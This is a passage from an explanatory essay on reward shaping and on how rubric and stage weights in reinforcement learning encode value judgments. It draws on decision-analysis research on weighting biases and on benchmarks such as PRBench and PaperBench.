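If the potential is a guess about value, the best potential should be the true value. Zou, Ren and colleagues proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) that setting Φ to the best achievable return from each state gives every best action an expected reward of zero and every other action a negative one. In the example, the true values are 0.9 at S and 1 at M, so moving from S to M and from M to G both earn 0, while returning from M to S earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The system can therefore recognize a mistake immediately. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so Zou and colleagues learned approximate values from a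 set of related tasks and used them on new ones.

Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave true values as potentials to an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid. The agent did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps when its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, but it did far better when they were all zero. If the estimates start too high, an action's estimate drops once the agent tries it, so the agent has to try every action. If they start too low, the first action tried ends up with a higher estimate than the untried ones, and the agent may keep repeating a poor choice.

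Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to every potential except those of final states, which corrects for badly chosen initial estimates without changing how the potentials rank the states. In theory the constant doesn't affect the best policy, and in their experiments it improved learning, including with neural networks. However, the potential must still be zero at the end of the attempt, so the constant also changes the reward for the final move. With γ at 0.99, raising every ordinary reward by 0.01 requires lowering every nonfinal potential by 1, and any move that ends the attempt then receives an extra 1. An agent may therefore spend its early training looking for ways to end the attempt, whether or not it has reached the goal.

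The size of the weights matters for a similar reason. With Φ(M) at 100, going straight is still the best policy, but the move from M to the goal gives a reward of 1 − 100 = −99. A new system with all its estimates at zero would rate that move as very bad after its first success. Müller and Kudenko's conditions imply that, when estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, every potential should be lower than that reward. The T-shirt potentials meet this condition, since the highest is 0.90 and finishing still gives a reward of 0.10.

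Smooth progress scores cause a subtler problem, because a robot that moves slowly and carefully may be penalized even when it is doing the right thing. If the potential rises from 0.500 to 0.504 in one step and γ is 0.99, the extra reward is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001. At this potential, an improvement has to exceed about 0.005 per step for the extra reward to be positive, and the threshold rises with the potential.

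Theory offers only partial guidance on when shaping helps. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit through the *reward horizon*, roughly the number of decisions between an action and a reward that reveals whether the action was good. When the horizon is short, a system can explore only a small, critical part of the environment. This fits Molinghen and Lenaerts's finding that delaying a bonus by a few steps made it less useful.

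Real training also stops before the system is perfect. Two potentials can have the same best policy and still leave a robot with different skills when the training budget runs out. With one, the robot might flatten shirts well but be unable to fold them, while with the other it might fold them badly. The theorem lets us rank these two policies by the task reward, but not predict which one the robot will learn.

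### The dispute over arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to reward actions than to score states. For a grid with the goal at the bottom right, the obvious advice is a reward of 1 for every move right or down. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential. A second learner estimates a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, using the negative of the advice as its reward. The main learner receives the usual difference between potentials. The arrival potential comes from the newly updated estimates, and the departure potential comes from the estimates just before that update. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would not change if the potentials started at zero.

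This method may not leave the best behavior unchanged. Once the second learner's estimates settle, they satisfy −advice + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = 0 on average, so the difference between potentials equals the advice. The main learner then trains on the task reward plus the original advice, and nothing cancels the advice.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identifies the error in the proof. A potential that depends on the action shifts each action's value by a different amount, so the learner has to add the potential back before it compares actions. The original proof added back the initial potential, which was zero, instead of the current one.

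A test on a grid of four squares confirmed this, using advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the shortest path, but the agent using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed the problem, but the corrected method learned more slowly from good advice than an agent with no advice. The potential grew more negative during training, so the amount added back was more negative than the amount used earlier in the reward, which discouraged the recommended moves.

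Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their method uses the advice to influence which actions the agent chooses and reduces that influence to zero over training. It recovered from bad advice on the small grid, and with good advice it sped up learning there and on two larger tasks. But the rate of reduction needed tuning. On the small grid, the best settings removed the influence after 5 episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice, so the rate is harder to choose when the designer doesn't know how good the advice is.

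Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this approach and others on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Agents received bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. Some earlier methods preserve the best policy by subtracting each bonus later in the attempt, and one subtracts them all at the end. With γ at 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps then requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Agents trained with this end-of-attempt method never scored a point, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Behboudian and colleagues' method did well at first, then declined as the bonuses approached zero.

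Forbes and colleagues' method adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. It keeps separate estimates of the game reward and the bonuses that each action will bring. All three versions they tested did better than the earlier policy-preserving methods. One version, which introduced the adjustments gradually, also beat the unmodified bonuses by a statistically significant margin. The method can go beyond the potential form without contradicting the 1999 theorem because it uses information about the particular task. Its guarantee depends on the quality of its reward and bonus estimates, which are poor early in training.

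### Rubrics and the missing task reward

These results all assume that the designer already has a task reward that ranks outcomes correctly. Bahrpeyma separates shaping, which adds to a task reward, from methods that replace it with a learned or generated one. Saying that a replacement leaves the best policy unchanged makes no sense unless the designer can show how the new reward relates to the original.

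Most rubrics replace the reward rather than add to it. For the chest-pain question, only the rubric's points define a good answer. If the designer treated these points as a potential, they would be subtracted at the end of the answer, and every answer would score zero. An answer that meets all three criteria gets full marks under any positive weights, but the weights determine how all the other answers rank. Raising the warning signs from 3 points to 4 breaks the tie between the two flawed replies in favor of the one that leaves out the ambulance. The theorem doesn't establish whether that is an improvement.

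Mathematics problems have a separate task reward because a program can check the final answer, but the theorem usually doesn't cover partial credit for wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor, for example, let a wrong answer keep up to half credit. A potential would subtract this credit when the answer ended, so all the wrong answers in a group would have the same total. GRPO compares totals, so it would again learn nothing from a group without a correct answer.

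If wrong answers keep their partial credit, the training signal returns, but the best behavior is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and one policy solves 30 percent of problems and earns nothing on the rest, for an average reward of 0.30. Another solves only 20 percent but earns 0.4 on each failure, for an average of 0.52. Training would favor the second policy, although it gets fewer answers right.

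## What value judgments do the stages and weights contain?

While a system still fails at its task, the stages and weights determine which failures it learns to prefer. The argument that this makes them value judgments has three premises:

1. Training ranks imperfect outcomes.
2. Under a weighted sum, the weights fix that ranking.
3. Ranking imperfect outcomes says which failures are more acceptable.

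Partial credit makes training favor some failures over others only if the system still fails sometimes, as most do, and failed attempts keep the credit they earned. Potential-based shaping removes that credit, but under a rubric an answer normally keeps its points.

Positive weights can't change the order of two attempts if one did everything the other did and more. The T-shirt stages come in a fixed order, so a robot that folded the shirt must also have grabbed and flattened it, and it always scores higher than one that stopped at flattening. The weights matter when training compares policies that reach different stages with different probabilities. Rubric criteria have no fixed order, so weights can reverse the ranking of two individual answers. In the chest-pain example, one extra point for warning signs was enough to put the reply that left out the ambulance ahead.

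### A sure near miss or a risky finish

Suppose the T-shirt robot could learn either of two policies. Policy A always folds the shirt but never puts it away. Policy B finishes the whole task in 85 percent of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest. With a weight of 0.10 on the last stage, A scores 0.90 every time and B averages 0.85, so training favors A even though it never finishes the task. If the last stage has weight w, A scores 1 − w, so it beats B whenever w is below 0.15.

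Many owners would be happy with A, since a person can put away a folded shirt in seconds. But if the robot packs surgical instruments and the last stage is sealing the sterile tray, a hospital would want B, because an unsealed tray is useless in the operating room. Putting the shirt away and sealing the tray might each take 10 percent of the task's time, so a designer couldn't tell from timings that failing to seal the tray is much worse.

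A weight of 0.10 on the last stage treats being sure to complete every stage but the last as equal to a gamble with a 90 percent chance of complete success and a 10 percent chance of nothing. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguish between measuring how much people value an outcome by which gambles they would accept in exchange for it and by asking them directly how strongly they prefer it. A designer who chooses a weight of 0.10 probably has no gamble in mind, but training maximizes average reward, so it uses every weight as if the designer had chosen it by comparing gambles.

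### Weights as exchange rates

Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when their aims conflict, have studied weights like these for decades. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for a loss on another. Morton and Fasolo accordingly describe weights as exchange rates.

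Their example is a choice between five London flats, each scored from 0 to 100 on four criteria. Cost has a weight of 0.38, closeness to work 0.32, space 0.19 and character 0.11. With these weights, one point on cost makes up for two on space. The most expensive flat, which has the top scores for closeness and character, gets 56 overall. A cheap, roomy flat that scores zero on both gets 55. Moving 0.02 of the weight from closeness to cost would reverse their order.

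Weights act as exchange rates between criteria, and the unit for each criterion is the range of performance it covers. In the theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, a weight measures the value of going from the bottom of a stated range to the top. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, illustrates this with a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. She would still turn down a job that paid only 10 Finnish marks more if it were worse in other ways, so saying that salary matters most to her has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much salary is at stake.

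People often ignore an attribute's range when they set its weight. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. In two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), weights did not change with the range at all when people were asked directly about importance. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) cites a wind-farm decision in which one participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a 117-million-euro difference in investment costs.

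Morton and Fasolo consider questions about importance in general meaningless and refuse to answer them. They prefer methods such as *swing weighting*, in which people compare specific changes from worst to best. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element of such analysis. For the chest-pain rubric, a swing question would be whether it is worse to leave out the ambulance or the whole list of warning signs.

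A yes-or-no criterion has a range too, because someone decides what counts as a yes. If the judge of the chest-pain replies accepts any list of two warning signs, the 3 points for that criterion reward a small improvement, but they reward a large one if the judge requires eight. Changing the pass mark therefore changes the exchange rate even though the weight stays at 3. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) makes the general point that the ranking of options depends on the scoring scales even when the weights stay fixed. The second premise should say that weights fix a ranking only together with the scales.

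A set of weights may also imply values that nobody holds. Pöyhönen describes people weighting four attributes by two methods. When they start by giving the least important attribute 10 points, they might choose 10, 20, 40 and 70. When they start by giving the most important one 100, the same people may choose 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 50 percent of the weight by the first method and 29 percent by the second.

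Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) found a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The weights that 336 people gave to three features of an apartment depended on whether the questions compared the other features with the most important one or the least important one. Sun and colleagues point out that such judgments are valuations, so researchers can check them for consistency but not against a true answer. A designer's weights always commit the system to some trade-off, but a differently worded question might have led the designer to choose a different one.

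### When nothing should make up for a failure

Some requirements should not be traded off against others. Marttunen and colleagues describe people with *protected values*, who will not trade certain things, such as an environmental good, for others, especially money. A designer can look for such a requirement by asking whether any combination of the other criteria would make up for missing it. Surely none would make up for missing the ambulance advice.

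A large weight solves only part of the problem. Suppose the ambulance advice gets 6 points, while the warning signs and plain language still get 3 and 2. Any reply with the advice now scores higher than any reply without it, because the other two criteria add up to only 5. But training compares averages over many replies. A model that always gives the ambulance advice and nothing else averages 6 points. Training would favor a model that always meets the other two criteria but omits the advice in 15 percent of replies, because it averages 0.85 × 6 + 5 = 10.1 points.

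Under a conjunctive rule, a reply without the ambulance advice scores zero. This lowers the forgetful model's average only to 9.35, so the model still wins. The rule stops the rest of a reply from making up for the missing advice, but high-scoring replies can still make up for the zeros in the average. A designer who can't accept the omission in 15 percent of replies therefore also needs a separate limit on how often it happens.

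The weighted sum also assumes that the worth of each criterion doesn't depend on the others. Pöyhönen observes that this is often false and that analysts usually don't check it. In medical advice, plain language makes correct instructions more useful but makes dangerous ones easier to follow, so no single weight for plain language could be right in both cases.

### How the cut sets values

A designer can change the value judgments in a rubric by splitting one criterion into several, without ever deciding that another criterion matters less. Suppose a rubric weights safety and completeness at 50 percent each. If the designer splits completeness into four items, for causes, treatment, side effects and follow-up, and weights all five items equally, safety's share falls to 20 percent. A thorough but dangerous answer then scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a safe answer that covers none of the four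 topics scores 0.2 instead of 0.5.

In this example the arithmetic causes the shift, and a careful designer could prevent it by giving each completeness item 12.5 percent. Experiments suggest that people who set the weights themselves often don't make this correction. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives, which were spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. This *splitting effect* appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgments. Weber and colleagues suggest that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to recall.

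*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) offers another explanation, which is that people start by giving every item the same weight and then adjust too little. Someone who never adjusted would reproduce the fall from 50 to 20 percent exactly.

The effect also occurs outside laboratories. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system and tried to remove the effect through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave an objective grew in proportion to the number of items under it. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some of the students treated the exercise as a calculation aimed at minimizing the bias, so their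 success may not mean much.

Researchers also dispute what the early experiments showed. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend toward equal weights for all items. If the average weight of each of five items is near 20 percent, an objective with four of them will get about 80 percent, whatever any one person thinks. In Pöyhönen's later experiment, which looked at individuals, splitting an attribute still changed its weight, but lowered it for some people and raised it for others.

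The order of the questions also matters. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 published environmental and energy decisions. In most of them, people weighted the main objectives first and then divided each objective's weight among its items. This procedure produced an opposite problem. In 71 percent of the 103 sets of weights that allowed a comparison, the average item in the smallest group got more weight than the average item in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two groups had nearly equal totals, so the average item in a group four times as large got about a quarter as much weight.

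A rubric writer faces the same choice. Weighting the headings first keeps safety at 50 percent but may leave a vital item under completeness with very little weight. Weighting the items directly avoids that problem but gives more weight to whichever heading has the most items. Marttunen and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish which set of weights reflects people's true opinions. Listing the items may even improve a physician's judgment, if seeing "side effects" written out is a reminder that completeness involves more than length.

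### Is a weight only an estimate?

The strongest objection to the argument concerns its third premise. A piano teacher praises a beginner's posture because she thinks it leads to better playing. Similarly, a stage weight may only estimate how much reaching the stage raises the chance of finishing. That is a matter of fact, which an engineer could get right or wrong without judging what anything is worth.

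A simple test separates the two readings. Would anyone pay for this stage if the task then failed?

| What the system did | What went wrong | Would anyone pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Folded a shirt | Never put it away | Yes, nearly full price |
| Grasped a Lego brick | Never stacked it | No |
| Took an engine apart | Could not put it back together | No, and the owner would want compensation |
| Advised calling an ambulance | Left out the other warning signs | Yes |
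| Proved a useful lemma | Did not prove the theorem | Often |

A weight for grasping the brick can only be an estimate of progress, because nobody wants a brick held in the air. An engineer can test such weights by checking whether arms trained with them stack more bricks. Taking the engine apart would get a positive weight as an estimate of progress, because repair requires it. The weight would be negative if it measured what the owner wants, because an owner would rather have the engine untouched than in pieces.

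The 5 points for the ambulance advice are hard to read as an estimate, because there is no separate outcome that counts as success and whose probability they could predict. A hospital could track whether patients survive, but the rubric would then be a means to improve survival, and its weights would need to be tested against survival data. Without such a measure, the 5 points are a judgment of how much the advice is worth compared with the rest of the reply.

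The folded shirt passes the test and also brings the robot closer to finishing, so its weight could be either an estimate of the chance of success or a judgment of how much the folded shirt is worth. The two differ when an attempt fails. Suppose robots that have flattened a shirt go on to finish the task 35 percent of the time. Then 0.35 is a correct estimate of the chance of success when the shirt has just been flattened. Once the robot jams and the attempt ends, the chance is zero, as is the final potential in potential-based shaping. A scheme that lets the robot keep the 0.35 scores three flat, unfolded shirts slightly higher than one that is folded and put away, and the chance of success doesn't justify that ranking.

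A defender of the estimate reading could reply that the credit is a forecast about training. Rewarding flattened shirts today may produce more finished shirts next month, even if today's flattened shirts are worthless. This is also a factual claim, which researchers can test by comparing completion rates with and without the partial credit. Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiment was such a test, and accuracy was nearly the same either way. But training may stop before the forecast comes true. The robot would then still favor whatever the weights reward, including policy A over policy B if the last stage weighs less than 0.15, even if the designer meant the weights only as a forecast.

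People also find it hard to keep estimates free of values. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) describes an experiment on pollution policy in which people weighed the cost of controls against the level of emissions. Emissions served only as an indirect measure of illness, so their weight should have depended on how much illness they caused and how bad that illness was. Nearly everyone gave emissions too much weight, and the error led to substantial losses in a simulated policy decision. In the model that best explained the results, people relied on their general attitudes about which objectives matter. An engineer may likewise give a safety-related stage a large weight because safety is important, even if the stage does little to improve it.

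### The case for equal weights

If weights are so hard to justify, a designer might make them all equal. The best-known defense of this is Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of measurements, such as test scores and college grades. In some models the weights came from *regression*, a statistical method that fits them to past cases. In others they were equal, or random apart from having the right sign. These are the correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes in four comparisons, where 1 would be a perfect match:

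| What people or models predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

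Equal weights did better than the human judges every time and better than regression in three of the four comparisons. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each measurement before its weights beat equal ones. The exact weights also matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information.

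This is good evidence for the estimate reading, because each study had an outcome to predict. It gives less support to equal weights in a rubric that has no such outcome. Dawes also recommends simple sums where nobody can measure the real goal, as when a university wants students who will flourish professionally 20 years later, but he argues for this by analogy with the measurable cases.

Dawes also notes that different weights give similar results as long as the measurements aren't negatively correlated. That may hold early in training, when some answers are better than others in every way. It fails once the model can improve on one criterion only by doing worse on another. An answer that scores 1 on X and 0 on Y ranks below one that scores 0 on X and 1 on Y if the total is X + 2Y, but above it if the total is 2X + Y, however well the two totals agree on average.

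Even where equal weights work, someone has to choose the scales. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add test scores and grade averages without first putting them on a common scale. In his example, one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers with equal weights gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly count and the first applicant comes out ahead. Serious applicants' test scores ran from 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1, still with equal weights, gives 1.13 and 1.30, which puts the second applicant ahead.

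Someone also has to choose what to count, as one of Dawes's examples shows. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would more reliably stop a person from shooting back, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, which mixed questions of policy with questions of ballistics. To separate them, the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The answers gave three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The top-scoring bullet was more effective and less likely to injure than the one in use, and the city council and all the other parties accepted it.

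Only eight bullets were worth considering, because for every other bullet, one of these was at least as good on both effectiveness and harm and better on at least one. Any positive weights would have picked one of the eight, which limited how much damage bad weights could do. But for each bullet, the experts' ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were almost identical. Weighting the three dimensions equally therefore gave about two-thirds of the total to what was nearly a single measure of harm. Counting harm once would have raised the share for stopping effectiveness from a third to a half, and the officers might have been given a different bullet.

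## How do people set the stages and weights by hand?

People set weights by hand in two main ways. Subject experts, such as physicians and lawyers, write a rubric and give each criterion points. Reward engineers choose a few weights for a robot or a game, train a system, and adjust the weights until the system behaves well. Both groups check their work, but they seldom check whether someone else would have chosen the same weights.

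### Points from physicians, lawyers and financiers

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics give positive points for what a good reply should contain and negative points for what it should avoid.

PRBench, a similar test for law and finance, uses HealthBench's scoring formula. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Each expert wrote questions that they or their clients would really ask, then 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for judging the answer. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels and then a whole number within it:

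| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | 4 to 7 | Clearly improves the answer but isn't essential |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | A useful extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A serious error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

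Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing a level first makes the numbers more consistent, but they don't compare this with choosing numbers directly. A second expert reviewed and edited each task.

### A finance rubric, item by item

One of their published examples concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which is its stock of cash and easily sold assets divided by the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. The user asks which early warnings to set and what steps to take to keep the ratio from falling too low. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points in total. The last column shows the scores for an invented answer.

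| The answer must | Points | Earned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give the formula for the ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Define one point of failure and use it throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Give at least three numerical warning triggers | 10 | 10 |
| Name all four steps to take after a warning | 10 | 0 |
| Give at least two ways to time payments | 7 | 7 |
| Recommend secured borrowing arranged in advance | 7 | 7 |
| Put the types of borrowing in the right order | 7 | 0 |
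| Explain how to swap into better collateral | 7 | 7 |
| Say which half of the ratio each step changes | 7 | 0 |
| Mention at least two daily cutoff times | 6 | 0 |
| State at least five key assumptions | 7 | 0 |
| Say how quickly each step works | 5 | 5 |
| Assign each step to a team | 7 | 0 |
| Derive the triggers by working back from failure | 9 | 9 |
| List at least three live measures to watch | 8 | 8 |
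| Give a backup if borrowing shrinks | 4 | 4 |
| Charge extra for trades that worsen liquidity | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **124** | **67** |

The score is 67/124, or 0.54. If the answer named three of the four steps and four of the five assumptions, it earned no points for either set, because each criterion is all or nothing. Adding the missing step and assumption would raise the score to 0.68. The rubric adds up points across criteria, but some criteria award points only when several requirements are all met, although experts were instructed to test only one thing per criterion.

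An answer that missed all four 10-point criteria but met the other 13 would also score 0.68. That answer is inadequate by the scale's definition, yet its score would be well above 0.51, the finance average of the best of the 20 models that Akyürek and colleagues tested. An answer that met only the four 10-point criteria would score 0.32.

The rubric puts 11 of its 17 criteria, worth 60 percent of the points, under practical usefulness. Financial accuracy has one criterion, worth 8 percent. The expert may have wanted that balance, or may have had more practical steps to list, as in the splitting effect. The criteria about working back from failure and live measures are also labeled "important" but worth 9 and 8 points, above the scale's limit of 7 for that label.

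This rubric has no negative criteria. Elsewhere in PRBench, an answer can lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. If this rubric had a criterion like that worth −8, an otherwise identical answer that made the mistake would score 59/124, or 0.48. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that awards the 8 points for avoiding the mistake and adds them to the possible total. The answer without the mistake would then score 75/132, or 0.57, and the one with it 67/132, or 0.51. Both formulas rank answers to one question in the same order, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from either, but they can produce different averages across questions.

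### Trees and categories

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate published machine-learning research from scratch. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the replicated paper's authors checked it. Each rubric took weeks to complete. The engineers split every requirement into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 final requirements for 20 papers.

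These requirements form a tree. A requirement's weight is its importance relative to the others under the same heading, regardless of how hard it is to carry out. If a heading has 3 of the 10 points at the top level, and a requirement has 1 of the 4 points under that heading, the requirement counts for 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percent of the score. When people weight the headings first, a heading keeps its share however many checks it contains, so splitting this requirement into ten checks would leave the heading at 30 percent.

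An agent that matches a paper's results has, by definition, replicated it. The engineers added requirements for writing the code and running it so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. OpenAI's model o1 averaged 24.4 percent on the full rubrics and 43.4 percent on a cheaper version that graded only the code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid."

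*ComplexConstraints*, a set of prompts with many simultaneous instructions, offers a way to avoid giving every criterion its own number. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, sort criteria into three categories and calculate:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

Bonus criteria can only add reward, and penalty criteria can only remove it. The numbers α and β set how much bonuses and penalties count, respectively. If α is 0.2, four bonus criteria are worth 0.05 each, and adding more divides the same 0.2 among them. If there are also ten required criteria, each is worth 0.1, so meeting two bonus criteria makes up for missing a required one.

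In their own training on *ComplexConstraints*, Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required and weighted them all equally, without using the bonus and penalty categories. The share of criteria that a small model, Qwen3-4B, met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. This was a single training run with no weighted version for comparison, but the result fits Dawes's view that experts contribute more by knowing what to look for than by weighting it.

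The experts put their effort into the criteria. Before writing them, they read several model answers and restated what the user wanted. They then graded a reference answer by hand, checked that the judge agreed, and edited the answer to see whether the judge's verdict changed as it should. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation, so the criterion's author rewrote it with a precise definition. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

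### What experts agree on

Independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of PRBench's criteria as well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed less on whether an answer met a criterion. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers from two models on 101 tasks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.589. If each expert said yes half the time, they would have given the same verdict on about 79 percent of criteria. Two of the three models tested as judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. PRBench's experts also scored higher than the published HealthBench figures on another measure of agreement.

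None of these figures is about the points. Akyürek and colleagues did not measure whether two experts would give a criterion the same weight. Mehta and colleagues describe how reviewers settled disagreements but not how often experts disagreed about importance. PaperBench's procedure produces one agreed set of weights for each paper, so there is no independent set to compare it with.

Two experts could assign every criterion the same level on PRBench's scale and still give the criteria quite different weights. For the liquidity question, an expert who used the top of the "critically important" range and the bottom of the others would give the four critical criteria 45 percent of the points, while one who did the reverse would give them 27 percent.

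A small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) suggests that people agree more about whether a robot did a task than about how well it did it. Two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the robot completed the task and 0.54 for whether it moved naturally. Neither rating is a weight, so this is only indirect evidence about how much people agree on weights. It would be easy to test that directly by removing the points from a finished rubric, asking a second expert to assign new ones, and counting how many pairs of answers change order.

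### Tuning a reward until it works

Reward engineers usually work by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward this way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reported the same in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. All eight research teams that described their process to them had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or changed what the sum counted until the simulated car drove acceptably.

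Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Drinking is a stage on the way to eating, and these rewards determine how much credit drinking gets.

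One participant chose a reward of −0.05 per step when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. An agent that stays by the water earns 0.5 on most steps without ever eating. If the food is three steps away, the agent has about a 27 percent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and the best policy is still to go and eat. If the food is nine steps away, the chance is about 61 percent, and the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry.

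The policy that earned the most reward was the correct one for 25 of the 30 final rewards when food and water were in neighboring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Most participants (83 percent) talked about how good each state was compared with the others, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One said of a reward, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Almost all participants used some form of shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

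### Weights that fit one algorithm

Trial and error also fits the weights to the system used in the trials. The engineer keeps the weights that worked best for one learning algorithm with particular settings, training time and environment. A large stage bonus might help a short-sighted learner find the stage but keep a far-sighted learner there, as the bicycle example showed.

To measure this effect, Booth and colleagues trained agents in the food-and-water world with 5,196 different sets of rewards and ranked the sets by true score. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the sets again. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

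One set of rewards gave the agent 0.1 for each step when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 for every other step. Over 1,000 repeated runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training, compared with about 12,600 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. An engineer who tested these rewards with only one discount factor would have misjudged how they worked with the other.

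Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One participant tried a reward function that scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, both common neural-network methods. Thirty reruns of the comparison also showed a large difference.

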